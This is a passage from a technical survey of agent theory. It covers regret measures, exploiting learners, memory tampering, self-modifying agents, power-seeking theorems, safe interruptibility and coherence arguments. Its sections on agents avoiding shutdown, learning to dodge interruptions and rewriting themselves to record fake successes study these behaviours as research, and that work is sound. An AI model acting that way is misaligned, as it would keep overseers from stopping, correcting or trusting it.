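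The set of all environments computable with this oracle has the required property. It contains every computable environment, and the best response to any suitable prior over the set is also computable with the oracle. A Bayesian agent can therefore assign positive probability to opponents as sophisticated as itself.

A program can approximate a reflective oracle ever more closely, but it can't compute one exactly or determine when its current answer is good enough. Leike and colleagues proved this for binary outputs, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the result to any finite set of outputs.

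A grain of truth is also not enough if the players don't know what game they are in. Suppose two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats "heads, heads, tails" and the other always plays heads. Under its prior, each is nearly certain that any departure from its routine would mean zero reward forever. Their routines earn an average of 2/3 and 1/3 per round, so neither agent ever finds it worth testing this belief, though either would do better by changing. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling avoids this problem because it explores enough. If all players use it, the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches 1.

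### Exploiting a learner

An opponent who knows a player's learning rule can exploit it. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) considers learners whose average payoff in the long run is at least what the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. In the game below, adapted from the paper, the opponent picks a row and the learner picks a column. The opponent's payoff is listed first.

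| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the opponent had to commit to fixed probabilities that the learner knew, the opponent's highest possible average payoff would be 0, the game's Stackelberg value. It could achieve this by choosing each row half the time, for example.

Suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and in each round the learner picks the column that would have earned the most so far. Many standard no-regret algorithms behave approximately this way. The opponent plays Top for 500 rounds, and the learner settles on Left, whose total reaches 50 while Middle's falls to −500 and Right's stays at 0. Then the opponent switches to Bottom. Left loses 1 per round, so after 50 rounds its total is below Right's. The learner moves to Right and stays there, because Middle needs all 500 rounds to return to 0. The opponent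 earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or 0.9 per round over the whole game.

The learner ends with a total of about 0, and playing any single column throughout would not have earned more, so it has no regret. However, it would have earned 450 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right. Swap regret measures this kind of loss by comparing the learner with a version that replaces each action according to a fixed table.

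Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an opponent can guarantee itself nearly the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. The opponent can't get noticeably more if the learner also has no swap regret, if the learner has only two actions, or if the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount.

The opponent in this game treats the learner's column totals as a state it can steer, because the learner's update rule is fixed and known even though the learner's choices keep changing. Finding the best way to steer may be difficult. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that the Stackelberg value can be computed from the payoff table in polynomial time, but proves hardness results for finding the best play against a given learner over the whole game.

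### Learners that anticipate other learners

Opponent shaping means choosing one's behaviour partly for its effect on what the opponent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced LOLA, the first widely known method. An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to raise its value V₁(θ₁, θ₂) against the opponent's current parameters θ₂. LOLA instead raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step and depends on θ₁. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learned to cooperate using a strategy similar to tit-for-tat, while two ordinary learners learned to defect.

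LOLA assumes its opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt in return.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got cooperation without building in any such assumption. They trained neural networks that take the history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma as input. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple opponents with random fixed rules, without being told which kind it faced. The networks learned to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting when the researchers removed the simple opponents or identified the opponent at the start.

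To find out why, the researchers trained a network against only the simple opponents, so that it learned to adapt within a game, and then froze its weights. The frozen network still adapted during each game, and a second network trained against it learned to extort it, getting it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two extorting networks then trained against each other, both became more cooperative. The results were consistent over 10 random seeds, but they come from small networks in one simple game.

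Meulemans and colleagues propose a more radical change. Their theoretical agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, using hypotheses about a "universe" that contains the agent, its way of learning and everyone else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to match its choice. Cooperating would then score 3 and defecting 1, so it cooperates. An agent that holds the copy's choice fixed would defect, because defecting scores 1 or 2 more than cooperating, depending on that choice. The first agent reasons as evidential decision theory recommends, and the second as causal decision theory does.

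Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses, play converges to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. Those beliefs could presumably still be wrong about the results of choices the agents never make. Convergence to equilibria based on the agents' true similarities requires further conditions.

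### What "the best fixed policy" means

Regret compares an agent with a fixed alternative, but the result depends on whether the opponent may react to the alternative. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, let the loss at time t, f_t, depend on all the actions so far. If the agent's actions are X₁, X₂, …, its ordinary regret for not always choosing y is

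E[Σₜ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y)].

The second term changes only the current action, so the opponent reacts to a past in which the agent never chose differently. Policy regret replaces the whole sequence:

E[Σₜ f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − Σₜ f_t(y, …, y).

Suppose an agent always defects against tit-for-tat for 100 rounds, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used above. It earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Always cooperating would have earned only 3 against the moves tit-for-tat actually made, so the agent has no ordinary regret. But if the agent had cooperated throughout, tit-for-tat would have too. The agent would then have earned 300, so its policy regret is 196.

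The two measures can also conflict. An agent that always cooperates has no policy regret here, but its ordinary regret is 200, because defecting against 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether no policy regret implies no ordinary regret. Tit-for-tat suggests it doesn't, since any agent that averages close to 3 against it must cooperate almost always and therefore has high ordinary regret.

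No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent who punishes the agent forever if it starts with a particular action. An agent that starts with that action can't undo it, but its ordinary regret is zero because no later action makes any difference.

Low policy regret is possible if the opponent remembers only the last m actions. The agent takes an ordinary no-regret algorithm, repeats each action it selects for a block of τ rounds and gives the algorithm only the average loss. Earlier actions can affect at most the first m rounds of each block. If R(J) bounds the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds, the policy regret over T rounds is at most

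τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

For an algorithm with R(J) = √J, a million rounds and blocks of 100, the bound is about 10,000(m + 1), or 0.02 per round when m = 1. The bound on ordinary regret would be 0.001 per round.

The table shows how far the agent that always defects against tit-for-tat falls short by each standard.

| Comparison | What changes | What the opponent does | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
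| Ordinary regret | Every action becomes the same action | Repeats its recorded moves | 0 |
| Swap regret | A fixed table replaces each action with another | Repeats its recorded moves | 0 |
| Policy regret | Every action becomes the same action | Responds to the new actions | 196 |
| Best history-based policy | The whole rule | Responds to the new actions | 198 |

The best history-based policy gains its extra 2 by defecting in the last round. Hindsight rationality is an intermediate standard because the opponent may respond to the change, but only from a point the agent reached.

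All of these comparisons assume that the opponent responds only to actions. In the first version of Newcomb's problem above, an agent that always one-boxes has an ordinary regret of 5 per round, because it leaves the 5 in the transparent box. But no policy earns more than the agent's 10, because the predictor is less likely to fill the opaque box if the policy sometimes takes both.

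## When something outside the agent can change its memory

The predictor in Newcomb's problem reads an agent's policy but doesn't change its memory. With many agents, however, an operator can edit the stored data, another program can overwrite the files, or a hardware fault can flip a bit. Each of these violates the third premise behind the fixed rule over histories, that nothing other than the agent writes to its memory.

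The step-by-step argument for the rule then fails, because the old agent state, the action and the observation no longer determine the next state. Suppose a win-stay, lose-shift learner pulls the left lever and gets a reward in each of two runs. In one run, nobody changes its memory bit, and the learner pulls left again. In the other, someone flips the bit before the next pull, and the learner pulls right. The actions and observations before that pull were the same in both runs, but the agent's states were different, so no function of the history can give the right state for both.

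### A bit that flips one time in ten

Suppose a cause that the learner does not observe flips its bit with probability 0.1 after every update. The learner now repeats a lever with probability 0.9 after a payoff and 0.1 after a failure. On the original machine it leaves the left lever with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the right lever with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Its long-run share x of pulls on the left therefore satisfies

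0.26x = 0.58(1 − x),

so x is about 0.69 and the average reward is about 0.676, down from 0.7. If the cause flipped the bit half the time, the bit would carry no information and the learner would average 0.6, like a fair coin.

The agent still has a fixed rule over histories, which is to repeat the last lever with probability 0.9 after a payoff and 0.1 after a failure. Flips that are independent of everything else have the same effect as random errors in the agent's own updates, so an analyst can treat them as the agent's private randomness. But the rule no longer follows from the agent's design alone. If we move the same learner to a place where its bit flips with probability 0.3, the rule changes even though the program doesn't. And if a person flips the bit for their own purposes, we can't write down the rule without first describing how that person decides when to flip it.

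The rule can also stop determining the reward. Suppose the machine decides before each pull which levers would pay, and a saboteur can see these decisions. When the bit is set to left, the saboteur flips it with overall probability 0.1, but only when the left lever would pay and the right one would not. The learner then pulls right with probability 0.1, as it does with random flips, but a pull made when the bit starts at left pays with probability 0.7 instead of 0.76. The learner's choice now depends on which levers would pay, which the learner never observed, so the machine's own payoff probabilities no longer give the chance that the chosen lever pays.

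### Two ways to restore a fixed rule

One fix is to stop counting the bit as part of the agent. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) proposed this architecture for a different purpose, to give memory to learners that can only find memoryless policies. The inner agent sees some memory bits along with the ordinary observation, and its actions include setting and clearing those bits. In one of their tasks, a cart must drive back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point, but it cannot see whether it is loaded. One external bit solves the problem, because the cart can set it at one end, clear it at the other, and read it to choose a direction.

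With enough bits of memory, the best memoryless policy for the inner agent makes the whole system behave optimally. *The act of remembering* (2020) calls the original environment together with the memory a memory-augmented environment, and points out that any standard learning algorithm can search for a memoryless policy in it.

In the lever-puller example, the memory bit could be replaced by a card on the table that shows "left" or "right". The agent looks at the card and the last result, turns the card over if the last pull failed, and pulls the lever the card shows. An outside flip of the bit then becomes an event in the environment that turns the card over. The agent has no internal memory to tamper with, and its rule for reading and turning the card never changes. Because the agent observes the card, the two runs that used to have the same history now have different ones.

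The other repair keeps the bit inside the agent and extends the history to include whether a flip occurred after each pull. The extended history again determines the bit, and the step-by-step argument still holds with the flip as an extra input to the state-update function.

Both repairs give the same pulls and payoffs, but they differ on who did what. With the card, the agent made no mistake when a flip led it to pull right. It responded correctly to false information, and what looked like learning was a change to the card on the table. With the extended history, the pull is still the agent's act, but somebody else put the agent in the state that produced it.

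With either repair, the agent still doesn't know what happened to its memory. The agent with the card can read it but can't tell its own note from a forged one. An observer with a log of every write has the extended history, but the agent never saw the entries about flips. An observer without the log has to use probabilities, which again requires knowing how the interference works.

### Whether an agent can detect tampering

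Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, ask whether an agent with unlimited computing power could at least discover that its environment had rewritten its memory. A deterministic agent whose program is intact sometimes could, because a recorded action that it would not have taken proves that the record is false. For example, a lever-puller whose rule never switches levers after a payoff can conclude that something is wrong if its full log contains "left, paid, right". Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent that randomises could check its record.

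An environment can easily change an agent's memory without being detected. In the paper's construction, the environment lets the agent act normally for N steps, erases the last half of them, changes the last remaining observation, and starts again. In the lever example, it might erase the last five of the latest ten pulls and change the fifth from a payoff to a failure. The agent then switches levers, as its rule requires, and the log still looks genuine.

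A trustworthy clock would expose the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that it would not be enough to protect agents that seek reward or accurate predictions. In some environments, these agents become predictable enough for the environment to forge their behaviour any number of times. An agent that seeks knowledge stays unpredictable, and they argue that an environment could deceive it only a finite number of times.

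They do prove that memory tampering can make randomness necessary. Their environment resets the agent's memory to the same state before every choice, and rewards only actions that differ from the agent's second one. A deterministic agent takes the same action every time and gets no reward, while an agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability averages 1/2. They give the random agent's average as one over the number of actions, but it should apparently be one minus that. The two values are equal for two actions, and the corrected one is higher for more, which strengthens their conclusion. Randomising helped the absent-minded driver for a similar reason, since neither agent can tell its present situation from an earlier one.

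An agent that knows its memory may be false faces a circular problem. To judge which environment probably produced its present memory, it needs to know how it acted in the past, but those actions depended on earlier memories that it can't trust either. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by treating all past action sequences of a given length as equally likely, though they admit there may be no canonical way to assign these probabilities.

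*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) considers a more hopeful case, in which the agent has a small secure memory that the environment can neither read nor change. The agent can store keys there for message authentication codes, short tags that show whether someone has altered the data they accompany. It can then use the keys to check a much larger insecure memory. This is like the card on the table, except that the agent can recognise a forgery, though it may not be able to recover what the card originally showed.

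### When the environment computes the agent

The environment may be able to change more than the agent's memory. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), it can also read and write the agent's code. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) then removes the separation between agent and environment. In an intermediate version of its model, the agent's program proposes a successor, and the environment determines which program runs next. In the final version, the environment carries out all of the agent's computations.

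They write π_t for the whole agent at step t, including its code and its memory, so the symbol is closer to an agent state than to a policy. The value of a sequence of agents is

V(π_{<t}) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_{<t}) [γ_t u(π_{1:t}) + V(π_{1:t})],

where the sum runs over every possible agent π_t. Here π_{<t} is the sequence of agents before step t, and π_{1:t} is the same sequence with π_t added. The distribution ρ gives the probability that the environment produces π_t next, u is the utility of the sequence so far, and γ_t is the weight on step t. The best agent is the starting program π₁, up to some maximum length, with the highest V(π₁).

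The formula contains no actions or observations. Nobody makes any further choices once the starting program is in place, and the programmers who chose it are also part of the environment.

This description reduces the learner with the unreliable bit to a sequence of bits. The bit switches from "left" to "right" with probability 0.26 and from "right" to "left" with probability 0.58. These probabilities combine the effects of the machine's payoffs, the learner's rule and the outside flips. A learner whose bit nobody flips would switch with the same probabilities if its levers paid with probabilities 0.74 and 0.42, so you can't tell from the sequence alone whether anyone has interfered.

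Orseau and Ring accept that the boundary of the agent may blur or disappear after the first step. They imagine an agent as a pattern of cells in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed local rules. The agent's utility is 1 as long as a small part of the pattern, its "heart", survives. The agent may drift away from the cells where it started, and π_t is then just the part of the grid that the utility function depends on.

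Hibbard credits the framework with making so few assumptions that it can express any way of embedding an agent in its environment, but he criticizes it for providing no way to compute ρ. Other theories of general agents estimate the environment from what the agent observes, but in this framework the observations have merged into the agent. Orseau and Ring themselves write that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". Hibbard concludes that the framework can't be the basis for building such agents, and suggests that an agent should instead learn an approximate model of itself from its past.

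This seems right as a point about engineering, but it is a weaker objection to the formula as a definition. As a definition, the formula has much the same strength and weakness as the table over histories, since something stays fixed but we don't know what it is. In the formula, though, the fixed rule belongs to the universe rather than to the agent.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

The premises also allow an agent to change its own program, as long as the program's text counts as part of the agent state. Whether an agent would choose to rewrite itself depends on how it values the future. Everitt and co-authors studied this question in 2016.

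Suppose an agent that plans ahead averages 0.7 payoffs per lever pull. It can press a button that replaces its program with one that pulls levers at random and records every pull as a success.

| How the agent values the future | Pressing | Not pressing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have then | 1 | 0.7 | Presses |
| By its present goal, predicting what the new program would do | 0.6 | 0.7 | Does not press |
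| By its present goal, assuming it will go on acting as it does now | 0.7 | 0.7 | Indifferent |

The agent in the last row makes a factual mistake because it ignores how the button affects its later actions. Even a tiny reward would make it press the button.

Hibbard proves that an optimal agent like the one in the middle row has no reason to replace its policy, assuming that it has unlimited computing resources and stands outside its environment. At each step the agent chooses an action together with the policy it will use next, and judges both by its present utility function, discount and predictions. A replacement policy could do better only by making a better choice after some later history, but the original policy already makes the best available choice after every history.

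The proof holds the agent's predictions fixed. Hibbard stresses that an agent can't use its existing model to work out the benefit of a more accurate one, so it has to judge models by how well they fit the past. He therefore treats improving the model as part of the agent's definition, not as an action the agent chooses.

The assumption that the agent can predict its successors is also demanding. *New paper* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) announcement of work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, describes a model based on formal logic. In this model, an agent that reasons about its future versions in one naive way can put off an important task forever.

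### Memory stored in the surroundings

An agent can come to use its environment as memory without anyone designing it to. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2020) describes a test for this. An agent walks up a wide corridor to a junction, with a reward at either the left or the right end. The tile at the start is grass if the reward is on the left and sand if it is on the right. The agent sees only one tile around itself, so it can't see this cue from the junction.

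One agent had a recurrent network with internal memory, and the other had a network without memory. The second agent also found the reward nearly every time. The researchers suspected that it walked along the left wall after seeing grass and along the right wall after seeing sand, so that its position stored the cue. To check, they pushed each agent to the opposite wall after three steps and let it continue. They estimated the probabilities below from 1,000 runs with the push and 1,000 without.

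| Probability of ending at the correct side | Internal memory | No internal memory |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand, no push | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass, pushed to the right | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Sand, pushed to the left | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The agent without internal memory used its position as memory, so the push changed its memory from outside, whereas the recurrent agent only had to take a detour. Undisturbed runs could not have distinguished the two, because both agents go left after grass. The push does not show that the recurrent agent's memory is safe in general, because the researchers tampered with its position and not with its network.

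In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) try to measure how much internal memory the surroundings can replace. They call an observation an artifact if seeing it guarantees that some other observation occurred earlier. For example, a folded page corner shows a reader that she has been at that page before. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, deleting the observation it points to loses no information about what comes next. The guarantee must be certain, so a page that someone else might have folded would not qualify, and neither would the card that flips one time in ten. They do not cover artifacts that give only partial information, which they leave to later work.

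In the experiments, agents learned to find a goal in a 13 × 13 grid whose cells differed only in faint patterns of noise. Some agents could also see a path or other marks on the floor. The simplest agents were linear Q-learners with 16 to 576 weights per action. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, so the total rewards below are the number of times an agent reached the goal, averaged over 30 runs.

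| What the agent could see | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights | 576 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

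Martin and colleagues say that an agent externalises memory if it does at least as well with the marks as a larger agent does without them. An agent with 16 weights met this standard when the shortest path was marked, scoring more than three times as much as an agent with 64 weights and no path. The gains were smaller for DQN agents, which they tested with two or three layers and between 4 and 32 units per layer. A three-layer network with 16 units per layer scored 4,313 with the shortest path, while one with 32 units per layer and no path scored 4,179, a difference that could be due to chance.

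The shortest path is an unusual kind of memory because the researchers drew it, and it contains information about the route that the agent never had. It guides the agent rather than recording where the agent has been. The number of weights in a linear agent also determined how much of the image it could see, from 4 × 4 pixels to 24 × 24, so agents with a "larger memory" also had a wider view.

The fading trail is the better test, because the agent lays it down by moving and the environment gradually erases it, but the evidence from it is weaker. An agent with 256 weights and a trail significantly outperformed one with 400 weights and no trail, but the 400-weight agent also did worse than a 256-weight agent with no trail. Between the two 256-weight agents, the gain from the trail was about 760, or 1.4 times its standard error.

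These experiments show that memory can be stored outside an agent's casing, but they don't settle whether that memory is part of the agent. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) revisits an example from philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers hold that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. Critics reply that relying on a notebook doesn't make it part of one's mind. Harutyunyan and colleagues would rather give up the sharp boundary between agent and environment and study how well the two fit together.

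Tampering can't settle the matter either, since a false address would send Otto or Inga to the wrong place. But more people can write in Otto's notebook than can alter Inga's memory, and that is the difference that matters for the theory of policies. The fixed rule over histories requires a boundary drawn so that outsiders can't change anything inside it without the change being recorded. A notebook locked in a safe to which only Otto has the key could fall inside that boundary. A chip in the agent's own casing would fall outside it if an operator can edit the chip remotely, as would a language model's file of notes if its users can edit it.

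## Theorems about AI behaviour that assume one fixed policy

Even after an analyst has settled what belongs inside the agent, a theorem may still cover only some of the policies the agent could follow. Some theorems cover memoryless policies, some cover agent-state policies, and some cover all history-based policies. A claim that holds for every history-based policy also holds for every memoryless one, because a memoryless policy is a history-based policy that ignores most of its input. But a claim that holds for every memoryless policy may not hold for every history-based one. For example, no memoryless policy averages more than 0.6 on the two levers when either could be the good one, but the history-based policy win-stay, lose-shift averages 0.7.

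Arguments about advanced AI often rely on results about power-seeking, interruption and coherent preferences. Memory hardly affects the power-seeking results, but it is central to the other two.

### Optimal policies that keep options open

Some researchers expect very capable agents to avoid shutdown and gather resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this claim for optimal policies in finite MDPs.

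Suppose an agent starts in a hall. It can switch itself off for good, or it can enter a workshop, choose one of three benches and stay there. The agent maximises its long-run average reward, so only its final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four final states (off and the three benches). Being off has the highest reward in six of these, and in the other 18 the optimal policy enters the workshop.

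The proof starts with any reward function that makes shutdown best. Exchanging the rewards of "off" and the first bench makes the first bench best instead. Different reward functions stay different after the exchange, so at least as many reward functions favour the workshop as favour shutdown.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

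Here V*(s, γ) is the highest expected discounted reward from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and the expectation is over the reward functions the agent might have. If each reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the power of "off" is 1/2 and the power of the workshop is 3/4, the expected value of the largest of three draws. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many different goals, and it need not involve control over anyone.

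Turner and colleagues assume a fixed policy in their definitions, which consider only stationary deterministic policies. They rely on the standard result that at least one of these is optimal for every reward function. This restriction loses no generality here, because memory can't raise the highest expected reward in a known MDP. If shutdown is strictly worse than a bench, no optimal agent chooses shutdown, with or without memory.

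The theorem doesn't cover agents that can't see the full state or agents that aren't optimal, such as the win-stay, lose-shift learner. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are partially observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to generalise but don't prove it.

### Agents that learn

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It covers any procedure that takes a setting θ, such as a reward function, and gives a probability f(X|θ) that the outcome lies in a set X. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some fixed exchange of the entries in θ turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n different exchanges do this and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many rearrangements of θ favour B as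 favour A.

The workshop's three benches allow three exchanges, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6. The appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* applies this kind of count to an example from the earlier paper. It shows that at least three quarters of the rearrangements of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown. The earlier proof showed that at least half do.

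The proof uses only the probabilities f(X|θ), so it holds whether they come from a memoryless policy or from an agent that never stops learning. Suppose a win-stay, lose-shift learner has three levers and picks one of the other two at random after a failure. One lever pays with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.4. In the long run, the learner makes 60% of its pulls on the good lever and 20% on each of the others. The good lever can be in any of three positions, and the left lever gets most of the pulls only when it is the good one. In the other two arrangements, 80% of the pulls go to levers other than the left one, so "not left" is more likely in two arrangements out of three, even though the learner never settles on a lever.

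Turner and Tadepalli give a similar result for a program that learns which first move to make in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The program tries the five moves, estimates their rewards and selects the one that looks best. At least four times as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the other moves as favour "down".

An agent may not be retargetable if it doesn't learn enough. DQN never gets out of the first room of the game, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere can't make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli think that Go-Explore, an algorithm built to explore, is probably much more retargetable. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

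Whether an agent is retargetable also depends on its starting memory. The slow Q-learner described earlier, which abandons the left lever only after 69 failures in a row, always goes left in a run of 20 pulls, whatever rewards the levers give. It therefore isn't retargetable over 20 pulls, though it may be over a thousand.

Turner has since rejected using optimal policies to reason about trained systems. Another researcher had objected that the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex and irrelevant to how agents behave. Turner at first defended the approach, but later wrote that he had been "very wrong to disagree" and that the error had made his work much less impactful. In 2023 he added that reward functions are not goals. Training usually uses reward to adjust a network's weights, and the resulting network need not try to obtain reward. This criticism applies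 less to the theorem about retargetable procedures, because θ can affect the agent through training alone.

### Whether the theorems support the fear of catastrophe

The theorems might be true and still give little reason to fear a catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that justifying this fear requires a much stronger premise, that many intelligent agents would probably pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An agent that keeps its options open might use them to benefit humanity, or for something harmless such as drinking green tea. Turner and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, so Thorstad seems right that the theorems don't establish the stronger premise.

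Thorstad also objects that if the counting argument were sound, the threat would be easy to remove. Suppose designers replace "off" with 30 harmless places where the agent counts sheep forever, which he calls Dreamland. If all the rewards differ, the best of the 33 final places is in Dreamland for 30 out of 33 assignments of rewards. By the original reasoning, most agents would go there and stay. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting places alike. But then we can't infer much from the number of places about where the agent will go, which also undermines the argument about shutdown.

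Another objection is that an agent acts on its own values, so its behaviour under rearranged values may be irrelevant. Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber, but that doesn't show that he could easily have become one. Adding more crimes to his options wouldn't show it either.

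Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say their count is a guide only in the absence of other information, and that designers usually try to choose good reward functions. They add that designers may still find it hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it depends on how training shapes an agent's goals, which their model leaves out.

Thorstad (2024) objects, in an earlier version of his criticism titled *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, that such models treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough for basic reinforcement learning to describe. This objection is weaker against the theorem about retargetable procedures, which makes no assumption about how the agent works inside. None of these objections depends on whether the agent has memory, so allowing for memory would not answer them.

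### Interrupting an agent while it learns

An operator may need to stop or redirect an agent before it has finished learning. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) ask how to keep the agent from learning to avoid these interruptions. In their example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn more by fetching boxes from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and someone then has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot gets no reward when this happens, so it has more reason to stay inside.

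They model an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy:

INT(π)(a|h) = θI(h)π′(a|h) + (1 − θI(h))π(a|h).

After history h, the agent follows the interruption policy π′ with probability θI(h) and its own policy π otherwise. The function I determines when interruptions may occur, and θ limits how likely they are. All the policies may depend on the whole history.

If π is memoryless, interruptions don't change what the agent does in the same situation when it is free to choose, but they can if the agent has memory. Suppose an operator forces a pull on the right lever half the time, and the agent treats the result like that of any other pull. "Always left" still goes left on every free choice. Win-stay, lose-shift goes left on only 67% of its free choices, down from 75%, because a forced pull on the right sometimes wins and the agent then stays there. Its rule is the same, but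 the interruptions have changed what it remembers. Once they stop, the difference shrinks by a factor of five with each pull.

An agent with a longer memory may still be affected by past interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong therefore call a learner safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it eventually acts nearly as well as an optimal agent that expects no further interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents, explains more simply that the policy learned after arbitrarily many steps should have the same expected value whether or not training was interrupted.

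Q-learning and Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, differ in this respect. Suppose an agent moves between two rooms with a discount factor of 0.5. In the first room, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second room, while b gives 0.9 and keeps the agent in the first. In the second room, a again gives 1, but an operator forces the agent to take b at least half the time, and b gives 0.

Always choosing a is worth 2 without interruptions but at most 1.75 with them. Staying in the first room and choosing b is worth 1.8, so an agent that learns the value of its interrupted behaviour will avoid the second room.

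Sarsa does this because it updates the value of an action towards

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent actually takes there. When an operator forces a′, the low value of the forced action lowers Sarsa's estimate for entering the room. Q-learning uses the highest value available in s′ instead, whatever the agent does next. In the first room it learns a value of 2 for a and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for b, so it still prefers a. Sarsa becomes safe too if it draws the a′ in its update from its own policy instead of using the forced action.

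The proofs for both algorithms require a finite MDP in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, even as its own policy explores less and less. The probability of interruption can't approach 1 too quickly, because interruptions would prevent this exploration. One permitted upper bound at step t is 1 − 1/log t, which is about 0.93 after a million steps. The guarantee covers only the agent's behaviour as t goes to infinity, so the agent may still avoid interruptions for a long time.

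Q-learning can lose its advantage if the agent doesn't see the full state. Sinha and colleagues proved that the values it learns then depend on its behaviour during learning. Interruptions change that behaviour. In the earlier example of two hidden states that look the same, interruptions could reverse the agent's preference by changing how often it was in each state. The proof for Q-learning therefore doesn't extend to agent-state policies in general.

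Orseau and Armstrong prove a result for a history-based agent, but it is an ideal agent that no computer could run. The agent has a list of possible environments. It mostly follows the best policy for the first one consistent with its history, and sometimes explores at random. A slightly modified version of this agent is safely interruptible, on average over time, in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safe.

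The result doesn't contradict the power-seeking theorem, in which shutdown is part of the problem the agent optimises. A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. This removes a reason to resist interruption, but the agent also won't prepare for a scheduled interruption, such as one at 2 a.m. every night. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

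### Money pumps and memory

Coherence arguments are meant to show that agents with certain preferences will harm themselves by their own standards. In the usual form, described in the book *Money-Pump Arguments*, an otherwise rational agent with such preferences would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. These arguments are used to support expected utility theory, according to which a rational agent acts as if it gave each outcome a number and maximised the average.

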